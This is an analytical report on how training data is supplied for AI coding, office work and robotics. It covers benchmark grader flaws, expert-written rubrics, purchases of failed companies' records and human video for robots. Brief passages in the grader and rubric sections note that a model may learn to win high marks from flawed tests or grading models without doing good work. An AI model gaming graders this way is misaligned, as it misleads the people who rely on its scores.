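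Even 160,000 tasks a year is still a lot compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. But the number of repositories is probably a better measure of supply than the number of tasks, because He and colleagues found that new repositories help a model more than new tasks in familiar ones. The tasks in *SWE-Universe* come from 52,960 repositories, about 15 from each.

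### Planting bugs

Builders can also put new bugs into working code, so they don't have to wait for programmers to make mistakes. *SWE-smith* (2025) asks a model to introduce a subtle error, alters the code by rule (by swapping the two branches of a condition, for example), undoes an old repair, or combines small bugs into a larger one. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. Making bugs for Flask, a popular Python tool for building websites, took 23 minutes and cost $2.47, or about 0.6 cents per bug. Together, the planted bugs broke 89% of the project's tests, while the real bugs in SWE-bench's Flask tasks broke 7%.

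Planted bugs can be unrealistic. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make them more realistic by training a small model on 13,407 real repairs in reverse, so that it learned to turn correct code into faulty code. The better version of their method produced a usable bug for 94% of the code versions they tried, with up to five attempts at each. When software engineers compared these bugs with real ones, they judged the planted bug more likely to occur in practice 61% of the time. Four AI models solved between 17% and 37% of the resulting tasks, but some of the failures may come from flawed tasks rather than hard ones, and pass rates alone don't separate the two.

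Even at 200 bugs per file, 88% of the usable ones were different from each other, so the supply does not run out quickly. But bugs in one file all concern the same program, so they enlarge a training set but add little to its coverage.

### Rebuilding whole programs

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed another use for existing software, called replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves exactly like the original. A grader can then give both programs the same inputs and compare the outputs. The internet is full of finished software, so the number of possible tasks is enormous, and each can be far longer than a bug fix.

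Barnett and colleagues wanted longer tasks because they measured supply in human working time. They estimated that an RL run as large as a frontier pre-training run would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years of continuous work. DeepSeek's R1 had used about six years' worth. If each took an engineer two hours, even 807,693 bug fixes would add up to only about 180 years. Reaching 10,000 years with that many tasks would require an average of more than 100 hours per task. The 10,000-year estimate is only an order of magnitude, because it assumes that future runs repeat tasks about as often as R1 did.

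Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) have since built such tasks automatically in *ProgramGym*. They began with 30,459 repositories and ended with 1,648 environments, a yield of 5.4%. In their version, the model gets the program's user documentation and can run the original program but can't see its source code. AI agents write the tests, and the pipeline discards any test that the original program fails, that gives inconsistent results, that a dummy program can pass, or that checks too little. *ProgramDistill* (2026) extends the approach to web apps, where a model uses the working app through a browser and rebuilds the missing parts.

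Training on Yang and colleagues' environments raised a 27-billion-parameter model's test pass rate on a separate benchmark from 34.9% to 42.8%. Without that training, having the model study the original, write code and review it in separate stages raised the rate to 55.7%. Adding the training to this procedure raised the rate by only another half a percentage point. The environments are therefore useful, but this experiment doesn't show that a lack of them was the model's main limitation.

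The difficulty of writing tests limits how fast training data for coding can be made. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that thorough tests take substantial engineering work. AI agents still write them badly. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the specifications of 165 programs, asked them to write complete test suites, and ran the suites on copies of the programs with one planted fault each. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults. Nearly all its tests were correct, but they missed combinations of inputs that would have exposed the other faults. Letting agents run the original program as well didn't help. When the same agent wrote the programs itself, its versions passed 92% of the reference tests. A model trained against agent-written tests like these could leave many faults in its code and still get full marks.

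### How often graders are wrong

OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks show how hard it is to make a sound grader, even when experts check it. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which was meant to be the clean version. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

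The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the prompt. One required a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the prompt. One prompt described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

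The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had trouble with them. The audit found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and left 362 unaudited. That is still a lot, given that three experts had already approved each problem. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, close to the maximum a model could reach without guessing what the flawed tests required. Some models may not have needed to guess, because OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

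OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In one task, the prompt specified a single space but the hidden test required two. VentureBeat reported a similar finding from an audit by the data company Datacurve, which judged that SWE-Bench Pro's graders were wrong on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. OpenAI attributes the problem to developers writing the tests to check one particular change rather than to recognise every correct solution.

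These errors affect training differently from benchmarks. A grader that rejects every correct solution usually gives the whole group of attempts a zero, which wastes compute but teaches the model nothing false. A grader that accepts incomplete work is worse, because training then reinforces that work. Engineers found this fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while OpenAI's AI agents found it in only 4.1%. Human review therefore still appears necessary for this fault, though AI can speed up the checking considerably. OpenAI says that models now find flaws that were previously impractical to look for at scale.

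### What is still scarce

Long projects are the clearest gap. Badertdinov and colleagues' typical task changes three files and 34 lines, and their method only works for software that fits into one container. This excludes many of the systems that companies run, which combine several services and databases. Long tasks do exist in benchmarks. In MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and the research organisation METR, models must rebuild 25 complete programs, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 the best model scored 56% and no model could rebuild the most complex programs. One attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600, so a group of 64 attempts would cost about $166,000. A lab may therefore spend more on attempts at tasks this long than on building the tasks.

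Most training tasks also include a description of what is wrong. *SWE-sweep* (2026) removed the issue reports and asked models to find and fix the bugs in a repository on their own. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them. The best rate was 13.4% in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. Missing training data is a plausible cause of the low rates, but searching half a million lines would be hard for any model, so the result doesn't show how much models would gain from better data.

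Design judgement is scarce in training data because tests don't measure it. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Written records of those trade-offs are also rare. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) note in *The Code of Theseus* that source code is abundant, but requirements and design documents are often missing, outdated or private. They had AI models reconstruct such documents from finished code, then tested whether an agent could use them to rebuild 29 software libraries. They concluded that the documents captured parts of the design that the tests did not, which makes this a promising source of data. But documents reconstructed from finished code can't recover the alternatives the programmers rejected or the arguments that decided their choice.

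Working with other people is also hard to reproduce in RL environments. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* says that most don't let a model collaborate with more than two others, and that their copies of office tools lack basic functions such as search.

The scarcest data may concern research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Labs can already build AI research tasks with a clear score, such as training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Choosing a research direction has no such score, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good, and nobody learns what the rejected experiments would have shown. Barnett and colleagues expected replication training to produce AI systems that program well but still lack people's broader planning and management skills. Labs can draw on their own staff's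 experience and records, and Barber and Denain list AI research among the fields where labs build tasks themselves. But each lab can learn only from the decisions its researchers have made and written down.

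## Can office and professional work be turned into training data?

Labs can turn office and professional work into training data, but people have to make far more of it by hand than in coding. Offices keep few complete records of how people do their work, and they have no equivalent of a programmer's tests for checking it. A lab can pay experts to demonstrate and grade the work, build a copy of a workplace for models to practise in, buy a company's old records, or record people on the job. Companies still competing mostly refuse to share their data, so labs have turned to hired experts and companies that have failed.

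### Finished work and how people did it

The web has plenty of finished office work, including annual accounts, court filings and market reports, but almost no record of what an accountant checks before approving the accounts. The published figures don't show which invoices she opened, why one total looked too high or whom she phoned about it.

Companies' internal systems record more of the work process, usually in pieces. 朱 (2026), in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了*, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, a workplace messaging service, somebody emails the solution, and GitHub stores the change to the code. Put together in order, these records come close to a demonstration of how to fix the problem. They leave out what the engineer clicked and typed while looking for the fault, unless someone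 recorded her screen.

### Paying experts

Mercor is a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI labs. 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes one of its projects, in which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

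Such a list is a rubric, and it lets labs use RL where no program can check the work. For the accountant's job, a rubric might give one mark for noticing an invoice dated after the end of the financial year and another for asking about a missing receipt. A grading model compares each attempt with the rubric and adds up the marks. An attempt that gets 12 marks out of 20 scores above one that gets 9, so training can reinforce the better attempt even if the model never does the whole job correctly. But the rubric contains only what the expert thought to write down, and a model may learn to get high marks from the grading model without doing good work.

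Experts produce this material slowly. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that OpenAI's Project Mercury was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models in Excel. OpenAI expected one model a week from each banker, and a reviewer sent back anything that needed fixing. A hundred people at that pace would make about 5,000 models a year, whereas an automatic pipeline could turn a year's new pull requests into about 160,000 coding tasks. If each model took ten hours, it would cost $1,500 before review. According to El Chmouri, the bankers submitted finished spreadsheets and the accompanying prompts. Unless OpenAI also recorded their screens, it got better examples of finished work but little record of how the bankers produced it.

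The highest advertised wages are unusual. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites offers of $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. A job board's survey of public listings, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, gives lower typical rates. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate depended heavily on the platform:

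| Field | Platforms compared | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 11 | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | 17 | $18 | $180 |
| Medicine and nursing | 15 | $37 | $180 |
| Software and IT | 18 | $30 | $110 |

The gap exists partly because platforms hire in different countries. Total pay also suggests that few people earn the top rates for long. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $930 each per week, or roughly nine hours' work at $100 an hour, so most of them must work part-time or earn much less than the headline figures.

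Finding willing people doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. 科技迷M follows an out-of-work content marketer who joined a project with hundreds of others, which a manager cancelled within about a week. Mercor then offered her another project, and the induction call came 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A buyer that can start and stop work this quickly can move into a new field in weeks. Checking the results takes longer, as Barber and Denain's interviewees also found.

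Invented tasks also lack the background of real ones. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and the training-data firm Handshake AI tried to fix this by asking contractors to upload work from past or current jobs, along with the request that led to it. This pairs a manager's actual instruction with what the employee delivered, but leaves out the steps in between.

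### Copying the workplace

Suppliers also build replicas of office software in which a model can practise. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* describes a mock holding company called Roots, which the data company micro1 sells to labs. AI agents in Roots do financial work and manage complicated calendars. micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, says that labs want the "noise" of real workplaces. An empty copy of Slack gives a model nothing to do, so a useful copy needs years of plausible conversation, including out-of-date files and colleagues who contradict each other.

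Labs appear willing to pay a lot for replica environments. Futurism's *Whale Fall* cites a report that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion on them in a year. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, but each task needs a grader, and for most office work an expert has to write a rubric. Replicas therefore reduce the need for demonstrations more than the need for experts.

### Which jobs have tasks so far

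Benchmarks and RL training both use tasks and graders, so public benchmarks roughly indicate which jobs people have turned into tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* starts from O*NET, a US government database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks across them. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that require a model to carry out work, not just answer questions. It then used a language model to match each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

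Only 924 tasks, or 5%, reached the threshold, and 208 occupations, or 23%, had at least one such task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The covered occupations include 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 21 of 51 in office administration and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Benchmark builders have tended to start with occupations that have a large total wage bill. Their benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI as lawyers' work.

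Mercor sells the kind of data that would fill these gaps, so it benefits if they look large. It acknowledges that using only 29 benchmarks lowers the estimates, and it left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered.

Benchmarks are also only a proxy for training data. Labs buy training tasks privately and may have thousands for an occupation that has no public benchmark. The map can overstate the data too, because it counts an occupation as covered if just one of its tasks has five prompts, far too few to train on. It is therefore more useful for comparing fields than for estimating how much training data exists in any of them.

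### Buying companies' records

Records of real work could fill some of the gaps, and a market for them grew quickly in 2026. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down and in April began brokering their data. It has since handled more than 150 sales and expects to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, which comes to less than $70,000 a sale. One founder received about $25,000 for his code and expected around $15,000 more for files and messages. Protege, which helps companies judge whether they can sell their internal data, handled at least $100 million of deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 朱.

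The largest known sale is of data from Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that shut down in May 2026. Google agreed to pay $10 million, or less than two cents a message, for data that included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. 快科技's *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据* (2026) adds that the data contained 30 million lines of code. Shao's *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (2026) reported that micro1 then offered $12.5 million, and found no reliable market price for a failed company's data.

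Nobody has published a test of whether models trained on real records do better than models trained on invented ones, so prices reflect what buyers hope the data is worth. Volume is also a poor guide to value. MIT Technology Review cites Nick Heiner, who builds environments at the data company Surge AI, as saying that one firm's Slack archive can be more valuable than all of another firm's messages, emails and calendars if its conversations are varied and detailed.

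Data sales from failed start-ups can't grow indefinitely. SimpleClosure says that 47% of its deals already include a sale of code or data, so the number of sales would only about double if every client agreed to sell. Beyond that, the supply depends on how many companies fail and how large they were. Failed start-ups are also an unrepresentative sample of the economy, with many programmers and few hospital administrators.

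### Recording people at work

A lab could capture the whole process of doing a job by recording people at work. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because an AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

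Buying this much work from contractors would be very slow. At 2,000 working hours a year, 300 years of work in each of the 923 US occupations comes to about 550 million hours. If Mercor's contractors averaged $100 an hour, its $4 million a day would buy 40,000 hours, and reaching the total would take nearly 40 years. Recording people in their ordinary jobs would be far cheaper, because their employers already pay their wages. Forethought's estimate therefore depends mainly on whether employers and employees agree to the recording.

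AI products already in use could supply similar data. When an accountant corrects a draft written by a model, the correction demonstrates what the model should have written. Depue expects this kind of feedback from consumer products to become a very large source. He also wants labs to persuade important companies to stop deleting their records, even before making an offer for the records. However, AI suppliers usually promise business customers that they won't train on their data, and Forethought describes "we will never train on your data" as the sales pitch that currently wins.

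Even a willing customer may be unable to hand over its data. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Salesforce, which owns Slack, has blocked other software firms from searching or storing Slack messages even when the customer permits it.

### Will competing companies share their data?

A company's internal data may be its advantage over competitors. If an insurer lets a lab train on 20 years of claims decisions, the lab can sell the resulting skill to every other insurer. Forethought accepts that companies normally refuse to share such data today but doubts that this will last.

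It argues that an AI company could pay the insurer enough for its data, because a model trained on that data could create value across the whole economy, far more than the insurer could earn from the data alone. The AI company could therefore offer more than the insurer's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares, and still make a profit.

The deals so far don't come close to this. The best-documented sellers are failed companies, which have no competitive position left to protect. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, an AI start-up, eight days after Warmly announced that another company would acquire it. Warmly's chief executive refused this and several similar approaches. Protege's growth suggests that other companies are selling more, but 朱 doesn't name them or say whether they sold anything a competitor would want. Forethought's argument concerns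 a future in which AI is far more capable and the gains from a deal are much larger, so today's refusals don't disprove it, but they do mean that a forecaster can't yet point to a case where it worked.

Forethought admits that owners might also hold out for a higher price or prefer to keep running their businesses. A reader of Depue's essay says that many publishers who sold training rights to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they value their data more highly. The reader gives no examples, but an owner who expects the price of data to rise has a reason to wait.

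Forethought puts more weight on a different arrangement, in which the AI company tunes a model on one firm's data for that firm's use only. The firm would keep the advantage it gets from its employees' knowledge, but that knowledge would now be in a model. The firm would still have to trust the AI company to honour the agreement, and its employees might resist training their replacement. Google's purchase from Spirit doesn't test this arrangement, because Google plans to use the data to train its own models.

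The main difficulty with a private model is having too little data. A firm with 20 accountants produces 20 years of experience a year, so it would need 15 years to accumulate the 300 years that Forethought's 1,000 volunteers would record in four months. A private model therefore depends on the large improvement in sample efficiency that Forethought expects.

Labs can also bypass an employer by hiring its former employees. In TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody argues that what employees know belongs to them. Many employers would disagree, and some of Mercor's requests are for more than knowledge. One job posting sought a start-up's co-founder or chief technology officer who could authorise access to its working code.

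### Privacy and consent

The Spirit sale took about three months to go from Google's winning bid to a judge's approval. The flight attendants' union sued, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that the union dropped its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Google also promised not to re-identify anyone and agreed to let an independent assessor check the data once personal details were removed. On 17 November 2026, the judge ruled that these procedures complied with data protection law.

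Privacy law therefore didn't prevent the sale, although this was a single US bankruptcy case in which a union could negotiate for the staff. Most start-up employees have nobody to negotiate for them. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that removing names may not be enough either. He expects someone to eventually connect the data points whenever such a collection is copied or breached.

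Contractors who upload files from their jobs have much weaker safeguards. OpenAI gives them a tool for removing confidential details, but according to Storyboard18, lawyers worry that the scheme relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential. A contractor's former employer may never learn that its documents are in a training set.

Protecting people's privacy can also make the data less useful. Mercor bid $5.2 million for Spirit's records, but said it would pay $7 million if it could receive the raw data and anonymise it itself. The exclusions also reduce coverage. A model trained on what Google bought may learn how an airline rearranges its crews after a storm, but will learn much less about how it investigates a near miss.

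## How fast can robots' training data be collected?

Companies have already begun recording factory workers en masse to train robots, much as Forethought imagines happening in offices. They can record millions of hours of people's hands a year because workers can wear cameras while doing their normal jobs. Recordings of robots accumulate far more slowly, and a robot still needs some of them to learn a task reliably. The speed of data collection therefore depends on how far human video can replace recordings of robots.

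### What a robot model learns from

*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a seamstress in a Chinese clothing factory who earns an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing a camera on her head. To take over her work, a robot would need to learn what she saw, how she moved and how hard she pressed. The camera records what she saw, and software can estimate how her hands moved, though less accurately when the cloth covers her fingers. But the video doesn't measure pressure, and she relies on touch to tell whether the cloth is aligned.

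A recording from a robot is more complete. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that an example combines camera images with the robot's state, and that the model has to predict the robot's next movements, for instance as joint angles. If the robot has force sensors, the recording can also include their readings.

The internet has plenty of video of people using their hands, but very little data that records the movements in a form a robot can copy. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimated hand movements from video in HumanNet, a collection of one million hours of human activity from the web, more than 800,000 of them filmed from the person's own viewpoint. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead used new recordings, made with an Apple headset that tracks every finger joint. Its 829 hours are less than a thousandth of HumanNet's total, but the movement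 data is much more precise.

### Five ways to collect it

| Source | Price per hour | Speed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control of a robot | 500–1,000 yuan | At most 24 hours per robot per day | Most places and tasks, and often touch |
| Grippers that people hold or wear | 100–300 yuan | As fast as people work | The robot's own joints and motors |
| Head-mounted video of people | 100–300 yuan | As fast as people work, during their normal jobs | Force, touch and exact finger movements |
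| Simulation | Mostly the cost of computing | Hundreds of hours of experience per hour | How real materials bend, slip and jam |
| Robots already at work | No market price | At most 24 hours per robot per day | Tasks that robots can't do yet |

The prices come from 易's enquiries in China, where a single range covers everything that suppliers record without a robot.

Remote control, or teleoperation, produces the data that most closely matches what the robot will have to do, because the robot itself carries out the task, but it is slow. According to Ma and colleagues, 50 people took 12 months to collect the 350 hours in DROID, a public dataset, and all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours. Even a cheap teleoperation station costs about $20,000. A speaker from the chipmaker NVIDIA said in a talk published by AI Engineer that the upper limit is 24 hours per robot per day, which neither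 people nor robots can keep up. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

A hand-held gripper has the same kind of jaws as a robot, so recordings of a person using one need less adapting for the robot. Generalist, a robotics company, collects its data with low-cost devices that people wear or hold. It says that people move faster and more fluidly with these devices than when they control a robot, which responds with a delay and gives them no sense of force.

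Head-mounted cameras are the cheapest way to record, but preparing the footage can cost more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who told the newsletter ChinaTalk that filming costs about 100 yuan an hour and processing another 500 to 700. That total of 600 to 800 yuan is about the price of teleoperation and far above the 100 to 300 yuan that 易 gives for data recorded without a robot. The estimates probably describe different products. Some buyers specify the lighting, the background and the exact movements, and may forbid the supplier to resell the footage. Ma and colleagues treat processing as work that software can do automatically, which is more realistic for bulk footage than for made-to-order footage. Video is therefore much cheaper than robot recordings for broad pre-training, but may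 not be cheaper for a customer who needs precise movements.

Simulation is by far the fastest source. NVIDIA reports that it generated 750,000 simulated robot movements in 11 hours for an earlier model, GR00T N1. It considers these equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration, or nearly 600 hours for every hour of computing. However, simulated objects don't behave quite like real ones. Walking mainly involves the robot's own body and the ground, which programmers can model fairly well, but cloth folds unpredictably and a plug may jam. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, describes researchers extending simulation from walking to aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts. If this works widely, simulation could supply much of the contact data that video lacks.

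Robots that already do paid work can record themselves at little extra cost. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours a year. But customers only install robots for tasks the robots can already do, so most of this data would be more examples of those tasks rather than examples of new ones.

### The 100,000-year gap

In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in the journal *Science Robotics* that robots' training data was 100,000 years behind that of language models. He based the figure on how long a person would take to read the text that a large language model trains on. For example, a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 12 trillion words, and reading them nonstop at 240 words a minute would take about 95,000 years. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is roughly 880 million hours.

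The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison depends on much weaker assumptions. It treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot experience, and nobody has established how many hours of one are worth an hour of the other. An hour of video takes up far more memory than an hour's worth of text, but most frames are nearly identical to the ones before them.

The estimate also assumes that a robot model needs as much data as a language model did, but developers usually start with a model already trained on text, images or video. *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA study discussed below, got useful results from about 20,000 hours of human video, or 1/44,000 of Goldberg's total. It shows that robots can learn valuable skills long before anyone closes the data gap, though not that 20,000 hours are enough for a robot to do every household task.

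The 100,000-year gap is measured in one person's time, so many people recording video at once could close it much sooner. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to recruit up to 600,000 people to film themselves. If they all recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would pass 880 million hours, or about 100,000 years, in about nine months. By the ChinaTalk expert's figures, filming and processing that much video would cost 530 to 700 billion yuan, or roughly $75 to $100 billion.

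Goldberg's figure is a better guide to how hard it is to collect recordings of robots. Teleoperation needs a robot for every operator, and 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would take 120 years to record 880 million hours. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. A fleet of 100,000 could record that many hours in little more than a year, if customers had enough varied work for them.

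### How quickly the hours are growing

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company had 270,000 hours of training data and was adding more than 10,000 a week. Other companies have since announced larger collections. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes Human-1M, a million-hour collection, and says NVIDIA has published a tenth of it. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on Memories.ai, a start-up that pays people to film their work. The hours below are all the companies' own figures.

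| Date | Company | What it recorded | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Generalist, for GEN-0 | People using worn or hand-held devices | 270,000 |
| April 2026 | Generalist, for GEN-1 | The same | Over 500,000 |
| August 2026 | 觅蜂科技 (Mifeng) | People using devices without a robot | Over 1 million |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA, Human-1M | Video with head and hand tracking | 1 million |
| November 2026 | Memories.ai | First-person video | Over 1 million in its first month |
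| Target for March 2027 | Memories.ai | First-person video | Over 10 million |
| Target for April 2028 | JD.com | Video of people in real settings | 10 million |

None of these totals is a count of hours of robot control. Generalist compared its 270,000 hours with other companies' robot datasets, but later explained that the pre-training data for both GEN-0 and GEN-1 contained no robot data. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA pre-trained its latest robot model, GR00T 2, on only 23,500 hours of teleoperation, compared with 403,000 hours of human video and 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers.

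Going by its two totals, Generalist added around 10,500 hours a week between November and April. This matches the rate it had announced, but shows little of the acceleration it described at the time. JD.com's plan requires about 96,000 hours a week. The fastest growth has come more from new companies and cheaper kinds of recording than from any one company speeding up. NVIDIA's human video also grew quickly. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that NVIDIA's DreamDojo model had trained on 44,000 hours, less than a twentieth of Human-1M.

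Totals also shrink when developers filter the footage. For *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with about 18,000 hours of human video and kept about 1,850 after removing clips with poor pictures, unreliable hand tracking or no complete action. At that rate, JD.com's 10 million hours would yield about one million usable hours. Other projects may keep more. Mifeng's recording platform accepted a little over 20 minutes of the half hour 易 spent wiping tables and doing similar chores.

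An hour of human video can contain more activity than an hour of robot recordings. Ma and colleagues counted about 45,000 action sequences in 100 hours of human video, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot recordings. The robot count is lower because robots move slowly and often stand idle. Human video also covers more places and objects. Its disadvantage is that it shows human bodies moving rather than robots.

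### What more human data has achieved

Generalist tested the value of its data by pre-training models on different amounts of it, then training each model further on 16 sets of tasks. It measured the error in predicting the next movement. This fell on all 16 sets as the pre-training data increased, and Generalist described the trend for each set with

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the error after the task training, D is the number of action sequences in pre-training, and D_c and α are fitted constants. Unlike the loss formula for text, this one has no floor, so it predicts an error close to zero with enough data. That can't hold indefinitely, because people fold the same shirt in different ways and no model can always predict which way someone will choose.

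Generalist's results don't support its broad claim that robotics was no longer limited by data, since more data still reduced the error on every set of tasks. Its highest success rates, up to 99%, also required more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves, in addition to all the pre-training data. The results better support the narrower claim that Generalist had enough data for model size to become a limit, as a model with one billion parameters soon stopped improving while models with six and seven billion continued to improve.

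*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by NVIDIA researchers, explains in more detail how human video can train a robot. Software estimates how the camera moved and locates 21 points on each hand. It then converts the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The model learns to predict these movements from 20,854 hours of video. Next, it trains on about 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data, in which people and robots do similar tasks at the same kind of table with the same camera positions. Finally, it learns each task from robot demonstrations, usually 100.

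To isolate the effect of the video, the researchers skipped the middle stage and varied the amount of video between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. The robot's average score on five tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The error on human videos that the model had not seen followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D),

where D must be in thousands of hours. (The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000.) Each doubling of the video reduces the error by about 0.002, so later hours help less than earlier ones. With these rounded constants, the error would reach zero at about three million hours, so the trend must flatten before then. Companies are about to have collections of that size, and should soon find out where it does.

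The small matched set was essential when robot data was scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, the full method scored 0.88 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles. Models trained without the video, or without the matched set, failed. *EgoScale* therefore shows that a few hours of robot data can be much more useful after training on thousands of hours of video, but it does not show that video can replace robot data entirely.

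Human video may even be better than robot recordings for the broad first stage of training. Ma and colleagues pre-trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On 25 tasks that neither had trained on, the video model's prediction error was 20% lower. The two models were nearly equal on the 15 familiar tasks. More robot recordings had hardly helped on the unfamiliar tasks, probably because the recordings came from a narrow range of laboratories and set tasks.

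In tests on physical robots, the video model succeeded in 90% of trials with unfamiliar objects, while a model without video pre-training never succeeded. The researchers did not run these trials with the model trained on robot recordings, so the only evidence that video pre-training works better than robot data is its lower prediction error.

GR00T 2 applies the approach at a much larger scale. It predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move, so it can learn from video that contains no robot commands. NVIDIA reports that increasing the human video from none to the full 403,000 hours raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. Average progress is not the success rate, and even the model trained without human video had gripper and teleoperation data.

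A few demonstrations of the task made a larger difference in another NVIDIA test. On 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% after one and 95% after five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time. The tests used different tasks and measures, but together they suggest that training on broad video prepares a model to learn a specific task from a little robot data.

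Generalist reports a similar pattern for GEN-1, which averaged 99% success after about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a model without pre-training averaged 19%. These averages match the results for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist chose the tasks and says that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task it has tried. Generalist also improved its training methods and added reinforcement learning, so more data was only one reason for the higher scores.

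In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59% success on ten short tasks from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds per task, without further training. With five minutes of data per task and brief training, success rose to 83%. If other companies can reproduce this, the data for each additional simple task will soon take little time to collect. Long and delicate tasks may still need much more data.

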